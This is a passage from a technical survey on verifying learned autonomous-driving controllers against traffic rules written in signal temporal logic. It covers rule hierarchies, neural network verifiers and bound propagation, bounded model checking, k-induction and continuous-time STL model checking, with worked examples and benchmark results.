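People make these mistakes as well. One of the two worked examples in the prompt is the rule that a car must signal "for t seconds" before overtaking. The formula given for it is

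G( overtake → P[0,t] signal )

where P[0,t] means "at some moment in the last t seconds". A single blink satisfies it. This is the "F where F-then-stay was meant" fault, turned towards the past, in the very example that the model is supposed to learn from.

Correctly encoded, the rule is a nice case of a legal time limit, and it can be written with future operators alone, which matters because many verification tools have no past ones. A car must have signalled throughout the last t seconds before it overtakes. Put the other way round, whenever the signal is off, the car may not overtake for the next t seconds:

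G( ¬signal → G[0,t] ¬overtake )

With t = 3 s and 0.1 s steps, the inner window is [0,30]. A car that overtakes at step 5 satisfies the formula if its signal has been on since step 0, the start of the trace, because the formula doesn't cover anything earlier. Adding G[0,29] ¬overtake rules this out.

*TR2MTL* did much of the hard work before any language model was given the text. It replaced vague phrases with definite ones, so that "a speed that allows for constant control" became a speed below a given maximum. A language model can suggest a threshold, but a person still has to take responsibility for it.

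### Rules that conflict

Formulas that are each correct can still be impossible to satisfy together. Alves and Schwammberger (2022), in *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification*, give the example of a red light with a green arrow, where one rule forbids what another permits. This conflict is easy to resolve by adding the arrow as an exception in the premise of the red-light rule. Other conflicts come from the law itself. Esterle and colleagues point out that German law gives traffic on the main carriageway the right of way over merging traffic but also requires it to let merging cars in one by one, without stating which rule prevails.

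Other conflicts arise from the situation. If a broken-down car blocks the lane, the car behind it can stay in its lane or make progress, but not both. Writing an exception for every such case is hopeless, so designers usually rank the rules. Manas and colleagues describe rulebooks, which put rules in a hierarchy so that a car that must break a rule breaks the less important one. Some rulebooks put all rules in a complete order, while others leave certain pairs unranked. Leaving pairs unranked may be more honest, but it can leave the car with two options and no way to choose between them.

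*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) works out the complete ordering for STL. A trajectory's violation of each rule is zero if it satisfies the rule, and otherwise the size of its negative robustness. Trajectories are compared lexicographically, so the most important rule decides and the next one counts only in a tie.

Comparing exact costs in order of rule importance gives silly results. A trajectory with costs (3.005, 100) beats one with (3.006, 2), because a difference of 0.001 in the first rule's cost outweighs any difference in the second's. Halder and colleagues therefore sort the costs into a few levels of severity. In their broken-down-car example, the rules, from most to least important, are to avoid collisions (levels 0 to 1), make progress (0 to 6) and stay in the lane (0 to 3).

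| Trajectory | Collision | Progress | Lane | Combined number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and returns to the lane promptly | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Passes, still out of lane at the end | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Passes, further out of lane | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stays in lane and makes little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Hits the car | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

Because the levels are small whole numbers, they can be combined into one binary number, with the most important rule in the highest bits. The lane level takes two bits, the progress level three and the collision level one, so the combined number is 32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane. This number gives the same order as comparing rule by rule, and an ordinary optimiser can minimise it.

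The cut-offs between levels are a policy decision. If two trajectories' costs on a rule fall into the same level, they count as equal on that rule, and a less important rule decides between them, which may reverse their original order. This is sensible for a speed limit, since 0.5 km/h over and 1 km/h over are practically the same offence. It's much less obvious where to set the cut-offs for clearance from a pedestrian.

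The robustness score also had to change. The two best trajectories in the table stray equally far over the lane boundary, so they get the same standard score, although one never comes back. The replacement score adds the duration of a violation to its size, with a weight that, again, somebody has to choose.

Earlier work took a similar approach. Halder and Althoff (2022), in *Minimum-Violation Velocity Planning with Temporal Logic Constraints*, planned speeds for an autonomous shuttle, giving up less important constraints to keep more important ones. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies* (2022) turns a ranking of rules into a single differentiable reward, built from STL scores, that standard optimisers can use.

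Alves and Schwammberger reject a fixed ranking of requirements, arguing that priorities depend on the situation and that no global order can be right. This seems correct for requirements in the middle of the ranking, such as staying in the lane, which matters more next to a cyclist than on an empty road. It is less convincing at the top, because collision avoidance should hardly ever give way to another requirement. Some of the remaining dependence on the situation can be written as conditions in a formula's premise, though this makes the formula longer.

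Ranked rules pose a difficulty for verification that they don't pose for a planner, because whether the car had to break the lane rule depends on what else it could have done. Mehdipour and colleagues describe a test of this kind, in which a trajectory fails if there is another one that violates only less important rules. The test requires a search over alternative trajectories, so an STL formula evaluated on a single trace cannot express it. The practical solution is to prove the top rules without exceptions and give each lower rule a premise that states when it applies, for example "if the lane ahead is clear, stay in it". Such a rule holds vacuously if its premise is never true, so the starting set must include clear lanes as well as blocked ones.

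## Why a neural network verifier cannot take the formula directly

Neural network verifiers check a single pass through a network, determining whether any input in a given range can produce a given output. The cruise-control formula concerns 54 consecutive states of two cars. An engineer can convert the formula into a question about a single pass, but the conversion increases computing time, reduces precision, or both.

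### What a verifier accepts

Most verifiers read queries in a format called VNN-LIB. A query describes a counterexample by giving a range for each network input and a condition on the outputs that would count as a violation. The verifier then either finds an input that fits the description or proves that none exists, in which case the property holds.

The cruise controller of Hashemi and colleagues has five inputs and one output. A query about it might read

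```
(assert (and (>= X0 30.0) (<= X0 30.0)))   ; set speed, m/s
(assert (and (>= X1 1.4)  (<= X1 1.4)))    ; desired time gap, s
(assert (and (>= X2 29.0) (<= X2 31.0)))   ; own speed, m/s
(assert (and (>= X3 40.0) (<= X3 50.0)))   ; gap, m
(assert (and (>= X4 -5.0) (<= X4 -3.0)))   ; lead speed minus own speed, m/s
(assert (>= Y0 -1.0))                      ; command, m/s²
```

This query checks whether the controller ever brakes at 1 m/s² or less when it is 40 to 50 m behind a slower car. If the verifier proves that no such input exists, the controller always brakes harder than 1 m/s² in these conditions. The query cannot establish whether the gap then recovers within 0.3 s, because it contains no plant model and no second time step.

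Version 1.0 of the VNN-LIB format assumes one network with one input and one output, which *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists as a shortcoming. People who need to check properties the format cannot express have therefore built the missing parts into the network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a power-grid benchmark whose network computes sines and cosines because VNN-LIB lacks these functions. Another benchmark adds a connection that copies the inputs to the outputs so that the condition can refer to both.

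Version 2.0 lets a query declare several networks, or several copies of one, and relate their variables by arithmetic. In principle an engineer could declare 53 copies of the controller and 53 of the plant model and equate each plant output with the next step's state. A solver could then share bounds between the copies, which it can't do if the engineer merges them into one network first. But conditions can still use only "and", "or", comparisons and arithmetic, without the temporal operators G, F, U and X.

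The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN has a more flexible interface. According to Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial, it proves statements of the form

F(x) > 0 for every x in B

where B is a box, meaning a range for each input, and F is any function built from supported operations such as additions, products, sines and ReLUs. F can therefore contain the plant model as well as the controller. For an "or", the tool needs one of several such functions to be positive, and for an "and" it proves each separately. Marabou, a verifier based on constraint solving, also expects a set of inputs and a condition on the result.

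Some requirements about time reduce to a single evaluation of the network. For example, "Whenever the gap is unsafe, command at least 4 m/s² of braking" constrains the command in each state independently of other time steps, so proving it over a box that covers every state the car can reach proves it for all time. The cruise-control formula doesn't reduce this way, because recovery depends on what both cars do over the next three steps.

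### Bound propagation in outline

The leading verifiers work by bound propagation. For x between −1 and 1, the function F(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.5x + 0.1 has a true minimum of 0.1, at x = 0, so F > 0 holds.

The crudest method computes a range for each part separately. ReLU(x) is at least 0 and −0.5x is at least −0.5, so F is at least −0.4, which is too low to prove the property. The bound is loose because the method adds the minima of the two parts, which can't occur at the same x.

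Linear bound propagation keeps track of how the terms depend on x by replacing the ReLU with straight lines that lie below and above it. Any line αx with α between 0 and 1 lies below the ReLU, so F ≥ (α − 0.5)x + 0.1. Choosing α = 0 gives a lower bound of −0.4 again, but α = 0.5 gives 0.1, which completes the proof. The "alpha" in the tool's name refers to these adjustable slopes. In a deep network, the tool works backward from the output to the input, replacing one layer at a time, which takes about as much computation as a gradient.

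If the bound is still too loose, the tool splits the problem into pieces, a method called branch and bound. On the half from −1 to 0 the ReLU is 0, and on the half from 0 to 1 it is x, so the bounds on both halves are exact. The tool can split the input box, or split on whether individual neurons are on or off. Li and colleagues report that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of these pieces at once.

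### What unrolling costs

To include time in the query, the engineer unrolls the closed loop into one deep network that takes s(0) and returns the whole trace. In the cruise-control case, the controller has three hidden layers of 20 ReLUs and the learned plant model has two layers of 10. That makes 80 ReLUs per step and 4,240 over the 53 steps, in 265 layers. If each can be on or off, there are up to 2⁴²⁴⁰ cases. Halving the time step to 0.05 s doubles the number of ReLUs.

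Nevertheless, Hashemi and colleagues analysed this network exactly in 260 seconds, without parallel computing. The starting set is small, so most neurons presumably stay on or stay off for every trace in it, and nearly all of the 2⁴²⁴⁰ cases never occur. The analysis time depends on how many neurons can switch within the starting set, which is hard to guess in advance. In another of their examples, a 60-step loop with 5,400 ReLUs, they cut a square starting set into 25 equal pieces, which took between 5.8 and 3,199 seconds each.

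### Worst cases

Researchers have proved that no clever algorithm will make exact ReLU verification fast in every case, unless a large family of other hard problems also turns out to be easy. The proof encodes logic puzzles as networks. In the puzzle known as 3-SAT, each clause joins three true-or-false variables or their negations with "or", and the task is to satisfy all the clauses at once. Represent each variable by an input between 0 and 1. The clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" fails only for the values 0, 1, 0, and

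ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃)

is 1 for those values and 0 for every other combination of zeros and ones. Adding up one such neuron per clause counts the failures. Two more neurons per variable compute ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), which is positive unless x is exactly 0 or 1, so the query can rule out values in between. A verifier that can decide whether some input gives zero on both counts has solved the puzzle.

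3-SAT is NP-complete, so finding a violation in a ReLU network is at least as hard as any problem in the class NP. It is also no harder, because once we know which neurons are on, linear programming can check the rest quickly. Exact ReLU verification is therefore NP-complete. This describes the worst case, and real instances can be much easier. VNN-COMP 2026 included 100 random puzzles in this form, with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all of them.

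Without a time limit, verification becomes undecidable for general closed loops with exact arithmetic, because a closed loop of ReLU networks can simulate any computer program. Two counters are enough to run any program, and a loop can store a counter n as the number x = 2⁻ⁿ. Adding one to n halves x, and subtracting one doubles it. The loop can test for zero with ReLU(2x − 1), which is 1 if n is zero and 0 otherwise. Deciding whether the loop ever reaches a given state then amounts to deciding whether a program ever halts, which no algorithm can do for all programs. A real computer has finite precision and so finitely many states, but far too many to enumerate.

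Proofs about particular loops are still possible. Suppose a verifier shows that whenever q = gap − 1.4v is at least 10, its next value is at least 0.9q + 1.5. The next value is then at least 10.5, so a car that starts with q ≥ 10 will always have q ≥ 10, even though the verifier checked only one step. Li and colleagues prove safety and stability this way. For stability, they look for a function V of the state that shrinks by a fixed fraction at every step. This can also give deadlines, since a V that falls by 10% per step halves within 7 steps. Finding a suitable V is difficult, and it often has to be a second trained network.

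### Errors that grow from step to step

Exact analysis is often too slow, so tools compute an over-approximation, and in a closed loop the excess from each step carries over to the next. Suppose the controller corrects half of an error e at every step, so that e(k+1) = e(k) − u(k) and u(k) = 0.5e(k). If e starts between −1 and 1, it is within ±0.001 after ten steps. A tool that tracks the ranges of e and u separately computes bounds on e of ±1.5 after one step and ±58 after ten.

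Linear bound propagation gets this example right because it keeps u as a multiple of e. It still loses precision at every ReLU that can switch. For an input between −1 and 1, the upper line is 0.5 above the ReLU's true output at zero, and the next step starts from this looser bound. Restarting from a fresh box at every step loses more precision, because a box doesn't preserve the fact that faster cars have smaller gaps.

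Hashemi and colleagues computed the range of the STL robustness both exactly and approximately for several loops.

| Closed loop | Steps | Exact range | Time | Approximate range | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional test system | 100 | 0.0150 to 0.0161 | 1,167 s | −0.0319 to 0.0256 | 35 s |
| Cruise control, learned plant model | 53 | 15.9 to 38.5 | 260 s | 11.7 to 41.7 | 24 s |
| Cruise control, linear plant model | 53 | 17.1 to 39.0 | 139 s | 17.1 to 39.0 | 5.5 s |

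The test system has to reach one region while avoiding two others. It does so from every starting state, but the faster method can't prove this because its approximate range is about 50 times too wide and includes negative values. Cruise control can still be verified with the approximate range, but only because its margin is so large. In the last row, the plant model leaves out air drag, which makes it linear. The approximate and exact ranges then agree to within 0.02, so most of the error in the row above probably came from the ReLUs in the learned plant model.

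### "Eventually" multiplies the cases

The response F[0,3] q > 12 holds if q exceeds 12 at any of four steps, and different starting states may do so at different steps. Suppose the starting states differ in one number a between 0 and 1, with q = 12.5 − a at step 2 and q = 11.7 + a at step 3. Every car recovers in time, since step 2 works for a below 0.5 and step 3 works for a above 0.3. But neither step works for the whole range, so a verifier that bounds each step separately cannot prove the response. If it splits the range at 0.4, it can, because q is at least 12.1 at step 2 on the lower part and at step 3 on the upper part. Each of the 51 possible trigger times may need its own split.

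Li and colleagues rewrite a mixed condition as an "and" of "or"s before verifying it, which can produce many clauses when temporal operators are nested. For the stricter response F[0,3] G[0,10](q > 12), expanding without simplification gives 11⁴ = 14,641 "or" clauses per trigger time. Nearly all are redundant. Every permitted 11-sample window contains samples 3 to 10, so q must exceed 12 at those eight. Six more clauses each require q to exceed 12 at one or both of a pair of other samples. These fourteen clauses are enough, but the person or program that translates the formula has to find them.

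### Vehicle dynamics between network evaluations

The controller issues a command every 0.1 s, and between commands the car's motion follows physical equations that are rarely piecewise linear. Drag is the only nonlinear term in the cruise-control equations. JuliaReach's *Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC)*, a benchmark page for a tool that computes reachable sets, gives it as 0.0001v². For speeds between 20 and 30 m/s, v² lies between two parallel straight lines whose values differ by 25. Multiplying by the coefficient reduces this gap to 0.0025, which is negligible.

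Steering is harder to bound tightly. A car's sideways speed is roughly vθ, where v is its speed and θ is its heading angle in radians. For v between 20 and 30 m/s and θ between −0.1 and 0.1, the standard linear bounds on a product are off by up to 0.5 m/s. That is 5 cm per time step. If the errors all add up, they reach 2.5 m over 50 steps, which is most of a lane. Halving the speed range halves the error but doubles the number of pieces to check.

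An engineer can also replace the physics with a ReLU network, as Hashemi and colleagues did, and accept a fitting error instead. A verifier can help bound that error. One VNN-COMP 2026 benchmark tests whether an aircraft-taxiing controller stays within a fixed tolerance of a simpler linear model, and nine tools solved all 60 of its instances. A query of the same form could compare a learned plant model with the equations it approximates.

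### Other road users

If the lead car's braking is unknown, the unrolled network needs an extra input for every step. The cruise-control starting set has four inputs, and 53 unknown accelerations bring the total to 57. Halving each new range once would produce 2⁵³ boxes, about nine million billion, so the verifier has to split on neurons instead. Three neighbouring cars that can each brake and steer would add 318 inputs.

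Faster tools can't remove uncertainty about the lead car's behaviour. If a lead car travelling at 30 m/s may do anything from holding its speed to braking at 6 m/s², its possible positions after 5 s span 75 m. All these positions are possible, so a requirement that fails at any of them is false. The remedy, as described earlier, is to assume a limit on the other driver's behaviour. One-step proofs have an advantage because the unknown acceleration enters only once. Li and colleagues give a condition for this case, which the verifier checks over all allowed states and disturbances together.

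### From the plant model to the car

If the verifier returns a proof, the proof applies only to the model f, not to the real car. Hashemi and colleagues trained their plant model on 1.5 million samples to predict the next state, but a model with a small average error can still make large errors, and small errors accumulate. If the real car brakes 0.2 m/s² less than predicted, its speed is off by only 0.02 m/s after one step. After 53 steps, it is 1.06 m/s too fast and 2.8 m too far forward, which lowers q by 4.3 m if the controller doesn't react. A margin of 15.9 is large enough to absorb that drop, but a margin of 0.4 is not.

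The usual repair is to add a bounded disturbance to the model,

s(k+1) = f(s(k), u(k)) + w(k)

and prove the formula for every w within the bound. Conformance testing helps to choose the bound. Engineers drive the real car, feed each recorded state and command into f, and compare the prediction with the next recorded state. If the largest speed error in a million steps is 0.015 m/s, a bound of 0.02 covers everything they saw. It doesn't cover ice or worn brakes unless they tested on ice and with worn brakes. A generous bound also widens the reachable set and can make a true property unprovable, so there is a limit to how much caution the engineer can buy this way.

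A smaller gap is that many verifiers model the network using real numbers, while the network in the car uses rounded ones. Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB at least requires users to specify the number type in each query.

### Where verifiers stand in 2025 and 2026

VNN-COMP is growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 benchmarks, and the 2026 results cover 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. Alpha-beta-CROWN won in 2026, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding tool, came second.

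The networks range from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but size is a poor predictor of difficulty. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved all 18 instances on the largest network, an image classifier, but only 123 of 200 on vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters. Most of the properties require that a small change to the input does not change the answer. The properties most similar to driving requirements are those in one-step proofs of safety and stability for controllers. Three tools solved all 12 safety instances. Two solved all 80 stability instances, and no other tool solved more than 9.

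The competition added a cruise-control benchmark with 50 instances in 2026. The organisers have not yet published its description, so the number of time steps per query is unclear. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved all 50 instances, with 34 proofs and 16 violations, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17 violations. Because 34 proofs and 17 violations add up to one more than the number of instances, alpha-beta-CROWN must have proved at least one property that Vibecheck reported as violated, and at least one that PyRAT did. No tool lost points for this, probably because the rules accept a counterexample that misses the violation condition by at most 0.0001 but do not count it against a proof. Two reputable tools can therefore disagree about a requirement with a thin margin.

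None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe contains a temporal formula, and the alpha-beta-CROWN tutorial doesn't cover temporal logic either. A separate competition deals with closed loops, and *ARCH-COMP26 AINNCS* (Sasaki et al., 2026) reports on four tools and 12 benchmarks. For now, anyone with an STL formula has to translate it themselves, using one or more of the methods below.

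| Obstacle | Method that addresses it |
|---|---|
| The formula covers a whole trace | Unroll the loop, as bounded model checking does |
| The query language has no temporal operators | Compile the formula into extra network layers, or evaluate it on reachable sets |
| Too many on-off cases | Bound propagation with branch and bound |
| No time limit | A one-step proof that the state never leaves a safe set |
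| Over-approximation error grows | Smaller starting sets, or exact analysis over a short horizon |
| "Eventually" and "or" | Split the starting set by the step at which the response arrives |
| Nonlinear dynamics | Linear bounds on each operation, or a ReLU plant model with a proved error bound |
| Other road users | Bounded inputs, with the assumption written into the formula |
| The model differs from the car | A bounded disturbance, sized by conformance testing |

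## Bounded model checking of a learned controller

Bounded model checking unrolls the closed loop for a fixed number of steps, k, and uses a constraint solver to search for a trace of that length that violates the formula. *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 1999) introduced the method for digital circuits. To use it on a learned controller, the engineer has to write the network as constraints the solver accepts.

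### The query

The solver receives one long conjunction:

start(s(0)) ∧ step(s(0), s(1)) ∧ … ∧ step(s(k−1), s(k)) ∧ violation(s(0), …, s(k))

Here start(s) is true if s is an allowed starting state, step(s, s′) is true if s′ can follow s, and "violation" is the negated formula written out over the k + 1 states. For the closed loop, step(s, s′) means s′ = f(s, network(s)). If the solver finds values that make the conjunction true, those values are a violating trace. If it returns "unsatisfiable", no trace violates the formula within k steps. Users normally raise k one step at a time, so the first violation they find is the shortest.

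The method was good at finding bugs from the start. Biere and colleagues removed some timing assumptions from a circuit that shares a resource among 15 users, which allowed a request to go unanswered forever. Their solvers found a violating trace in about a second, while an established model checker took 24 minutes. For the correct circuit, they could only show that no violation of length 5 or 10 exists, because they did not know how long a violation might be.

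For the cruise-control requirement, with q = gap − 1.4v as before, the negated formula is

F[0,50]( q < 10 ∧ G[0,3] q ≤ 12 )

Negation turns the "eventually" into "always", so the engineer no longer has to split the starting set by recovery step. The solver looks for a single trace that misses the threshold at all four samples. The formula adds little to the encoding. It needs one binary variable and four inequalities for each of the 51 possible trigger times, while the unrolled networks contain 4,240 ReLUs.

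### Loops and infinite traces

An LTL formula without time windows is evaluated over infinite traces, but the solver has only k + 1 states. Biere and colleagues therefore use loops to represent infinite traces. If the last state, s(k), has a transition to an earlier state s(m), the finite trace represents an infinite one that repeats s(m), …, s(k) forever.

Their example is a three-bit shift register that should become empty after three shifts. A bug feeds in a 1 each time instead of a 0. The requirement is F(empty), so a violation is a trace on which the register is never empty. Three non-empty states in a row don't prove a violation, since the fourth might be empty. But if all three bits are 1, the next state is the same, so the register loops there forever and violates the requirement.

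The encoding therefore has two versions of each operator. The table gives the condition for a formula to hold at step i, when p and q are predicates.

| Formula | Trace without a loop | Trace that loops from k back to m |
|---|---|---|
| X p | p at i+1; false if i = k | p at i+1, or at m if i = k |
| F p | p at some step from i to k | p at some step from min(i, m) to k |
| G p | false | p at every step from min(i, m) to k |
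| p U q | q at some step j from i to k, and p from i to j−1 | the same, or q at some step j from m to i−1, and p from i to k and from m to j−1 |

The full query allows either a trace with no loop or a trace that loops from s(k) back to any state s(m) among the k + 1 states, which adds the constraint step(s(k), s(m)). Without a loop, G p counts as false because p might fail at step k + 1.

In a system with finitely many states, every violated LTL formula has a looping trace that violates it, so the search always finds one if k is large enough. This guarantee doesn't extend to a car, which has infinitely many states. For example, a car that halves its speed every second never stops and never repeats a speed, so it violates F(speed = 0) without looping. Loop search can still find some useful violations, such as when a car settles at a constant speed with a constant gap that is too small. To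 find these, the state must consist of gaps and speeds, because a moving car never returns to the same position.

### Encoding a ReLU

Circuits consist of true-or-false values, whereas a network computes with real numbers. One way to encode it is as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a set of linear inequalities in which some variables may only be 0 or 1. Suppose a ReLU has input x and output y, and x is known to lie between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Add a 0-or-1 variable δ and require

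y ≥ 0,  y ≥ x,  y ≤ uδ,  y ≤ x − l(1 − δ)

If δ = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force y = x, and y ≥ 0 then forces x ≥ 0. If δ = 0, the first and third force y = 0, and y ≥ x forces x ≤ 0. These are the two branches of the ReLU. A neuron whose input cannot change sign can be encoded without δ.

A MILP solver first lets every δ take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. If this program has no solution, the query is unsatisfiable. Otherwise the solver fixes one δ at 0 and then at 1, and repeats the process. Tight bounds make the first step much stronger. At x = 0 the relaxed constraints allow y to be as high as −lu/(u − l), which is 0.5 for bounds of ±1 and 50 for bounds of ±100. The bounds must also be correct. If u is 10 but x can reach 12, the constraints have no solution at x = 12, so the search omits that trace and the solver may "prove" a false property.

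The alternative is to give the two branches to a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which combines logical search with arithmetic:

(x > 0 ∧ y = x) ∨ (x ≤ 0 ∧ y = 0)

The solver picks a branch for some of the ReLUs, checks whether the resulting linear inequalities have a solution, and backtracks if they don't. It can record which choices caused the conflict and avoid that combination later. This encoding needs no bounds, although good bounds let the solver determine the branch for many ReLUs without guessing. Both encodings are exact for ReLU networks with linear or ReLU plant models.

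### Two steps of braking by hand

A car enters roadworks and must be down to 12 m/s within two steps of one second each, so the requirement is F[0,2](v ≤ 12). The controller has one ReLU, and b is the speed it takes off in one step:

b(k) = ReLU(0.5v(k) − 5),  v(k+1) = v(k) − b(k)

Starting speeds run from 8 to 20 m/s, so the first ReLU's input lies between −1 and 5. Its constraints are

b(0) ≥ 0,  b(0) ≥ 0.5v(0) − 5,  b(0) ≤ 5δ,  b(0) ≤ 0.5v(0) − 5 + (1 − δ)

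The second step has the same constraints with different bounds. Subtracting the range of b(0) from the range of v(0) gives bounds of 3 and 20 for v(1), although v(1) actually lies between 8 and 15.

A violation needs v(0), v(1) and v(2) all above 12. Two ReLUs give four combinations of on and off, but a ReLU is on whenever the speed is above 10, so only one combination is left. In that case

v(1) = 0.5v(0) + 5,  v(2) = 0.25v(0) + 7.5

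and v(2) is above 12 exactly when v(0) is above 18. The solver can return the trace 20, 15, 12.5.

If the starting speed is at most 18 instead, there is no violation, and a MILP solver can prove it without fixing either δ. The constraint b ≥ 0.5v − 5 holds in both branches, so v(1) is at most 14 and v(2) at most 12. This lower limit on b is enough because a violation would require too little braking. To rule out a violation caused by too much braking, the solver would need the upper limits on b, which depend on δ.

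A starting speed of exactly 18 m/s gives the trace 18, 14, 12, which meets the requirement. MILP solvers don't accept strict inequalities, so a user who replaces v(2) > 12 with v(2) ≥ 12 gets this trace back as a violation. Using v(2) ≥ 12.001 avoids that but misses any violation smaller than 1 mm/s.

### How large the bound has to be

For an STL formula with a finite horizon H, k = H is enough, which is 53 steps for the cruise-control formula. If the solver covers every starting state and returns "unsatisfiable", this fully proves the formula for the model. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) shows that this bounded problem is decidable for piecewise-linear systems.

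Proving an "always" with no time limit requires a different argument. One option is k-induction, which has two parts:

- Base case: no trace from the starting set violates the property in its first k states.
- Induction step: whenever k consecutive states satisfy the property, so does the next one. The k states may begin anywhere, including in states that the car can never reach.

Together these prove the property for all time. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) gives both queries in a form that a neural network verifier accepts.

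Consider the roadworks car again, but with brakes that respond one step late. The state is now the pair (v, b), with

v(k+1) = v(k) − b(k),  b(k+1) = ReLU(0.5v(k) − 5)

The car starts at 20 m/s or less with b = 0, and the property is that v never exceeds 20. With k = 1 the induction step fails, because the state v = 20, b = −1 satisfies the property but is followed by v = 21. Braking is never negative in this loop, but the induction step covers unreachable states too. With k = 2 the induction step, a query over three states, succeeds. The b in the second state is the output of a ReLU, so it is at least 0 and the third speed can't exceed the second. The base case holds because the first two speeds are equal. Together, the base case and the induction step prove the property for runs of any length.

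A true property can also resist k-induction for every k. Take a car following another at gap g with closing speed c, whose controller only reacts to closing speeds above 1 m/s:

g(k+1) = g(k) − c(k),  c(k+1) = c(k) − ReLU(c(k) − 1)

If every run starts with a gap of at least 20 m and c ≤ 0, the gap never shrinks and g > 0 always holds. But an arbitrary state may have c = 1. From a gap of k metres, the car then passes through k states with a positive gap and hits the lead car on the next step. Such a path exists for every k, so raising k never helps.

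The induction step lacked the assumption that c ≤ 0. Adding it gives the combined property g > 0 and c ≤ 0, which passes with k = 1. This property is an inductive invariant, meaning that it holds at the start and every step preserves it. The trace from the failed proof is still useful because it shows a real collision from any start with c = 1.

An invariant also shortens deadline queries. If every reachable state lies in a set R, the engineer can check "q < 10 → F[0,3] q > 12" from every state in R. This takes 3 steps instead of 53 and covers all time steps. However, R will usually be larger than the starting set and may include states from which recovery is impossible.

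Finding the invariant is the hard part. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) takes it from a hand-built model proved safe in a theorem prover. It then remains to check that, for every input inside the invariant, the network gives a command the model allows. This is a property of a single pass through the network. A barrier certificate replaces the invariant with a numerical function of the state that is low at the start and high in every unsafe state. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) uses a version that covers several steps at a time, as in k-induction.

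### Experiments on learned controllers

In *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) report one of the early tests on neural controllers. They tested three trained controllers, for an inverted pendulum, a quadcopter and a satellite, each with a two-variable state and linear dynamics. The safety property required the state to stay inside a given region. For the pendulum, the angle and angular velocity each had to stay within ±0.5.

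They compared two ways of checking the controller. ReluPlex, an SMT solver for ReLU networks, needed a separate query for each number of steps and started from scratch every time. Their own method divides the set of states into polygons on which the network is linear, computes exactly where each polygon goes in one step, and starts the next step from the result. Each run was limited to one hour and 16 processor cores.

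| Controller | Steps checked by Sotoudeh and Thakur | Steps checked by ReluPlex |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 51, violation found | 2 |
| Quadcopter | 25 | 6 |
| Satellite | 13 | 4 |

The pendulum violation took about 30 minutes to find and first appears at step 51. A check that stopped at 50 steps would have found no violation, so a clean result at a bound k chosen for convenience gives little assurance about later steps.

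The comparison favours the polygon method, which works only on two-dimensional sets of states. The cruise-control starting set has four dimensions. The networks originally used tanh, a smooth activation function, but Sotoudeh and Thakur replaced it with a piecewise-linear version that differs from it by up to 0.24. The violation was therefore found in the altered network, and someone would have to replay it on the original to show that it occurs there too.

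Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied controllers for computer networks. Their earlier tool, whiRL 1.0, used bounded model checking with the verifier Marabou and found violations, but it could prove little about long runs. whiRL 2.0 alternates between a bounded search and a k-induction query, raising k until one is conclusive or time runs out.

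The main example, Aurora, sets how fast to send internet traffic. It has 30 inputs, describing the last 10 observations, and 48 ReLUs. Two requirements were that Aurora eventually speeds up if conditions stay excellent and eventually slows down if they stay poor. To prove each property, the tool shows that Aurora cannot go through k consecutive states without the desired action, whichever state it starts from. This took a few seconds for the speed-up property, with k = 2, and about 4.5 hours for the slow-down property, with k = 5.

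This kind of proof also gives a deadline. If five consecutive states without a slowdown can't occur, Aurora slows down at least once in any five steps of poor conditions. In STL, this is a window of [0,4], which is more useful than the original "eventually".

The queries were manageable partly because consecutive inputs overlap. Five inputs of 30 numbers would make 150 unknowns, but each input shares nine of its ten observations with the next, which leaves 42. A driving controller that receives a short history of measurements has the same structure. But Aurora's model places few limits on what the network does next, while a car's next state must follow from the plant model.

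Aurora sometimes slows down in excellent conditions, which violates one of the properties Amir and colleagues checked, so they used binary search to find the largest slowdown that can occur. Starting from a deadline that a cruise controller misses, the same technique would find the shortest one it can meet.

### Continuous time and STLmc

The queries so far check the state only at sampled times. *STLmc* (Yu, Lee and Bae, 2022) presents a bounded model checker for STL in continuous time. The tool checks hybrid automata, which switch between modes such as "heater on" and "heater off" and follow a differential equation within each mode.

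Continuous time contains infinitely many moments, so the solver needs a finite set of them that decides the formula. Bae and Lee's method, called syntactic separation, cuts the formula at the moments when some part of it changes between true and false. For example, if p changes at time 2, F[0,5] p becomes "p at some time before 2, or p at some time from 2 to 5". Each part then depends on its own stretch of time. The cutting times are unknowns that the solver chooses. According to POSTECH's project web page, *SMT-Based Model Checking for Signal Temporal Logic*, this turns the STL formula into ordinary linear constraints.

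STLmc also lets the user demand a margin. To prove that the STL robustness is at least ε, it makes every predicate harder to satisfy by ε and checks the new formula as true or false. With ε = 0.5, the cruise-control requirement becomes

G[0,50]( q < 10.5 → F[0,3] q ≥ 12.5 )

The trigger moves up as well as the response, because a trigger that fires more often makes the requirement stricter. The paper's definition has the plus and minus signs swapped.

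STLmc checks traces only up to a time bound and a bound N on the total number of mode switches and changes of truth value. It can miss a violation within the time bound if the trace has more than N of these switches and changes. The tests used N = 20 for linear motion, 10 for polynomial motion and 5 for general differential equations.

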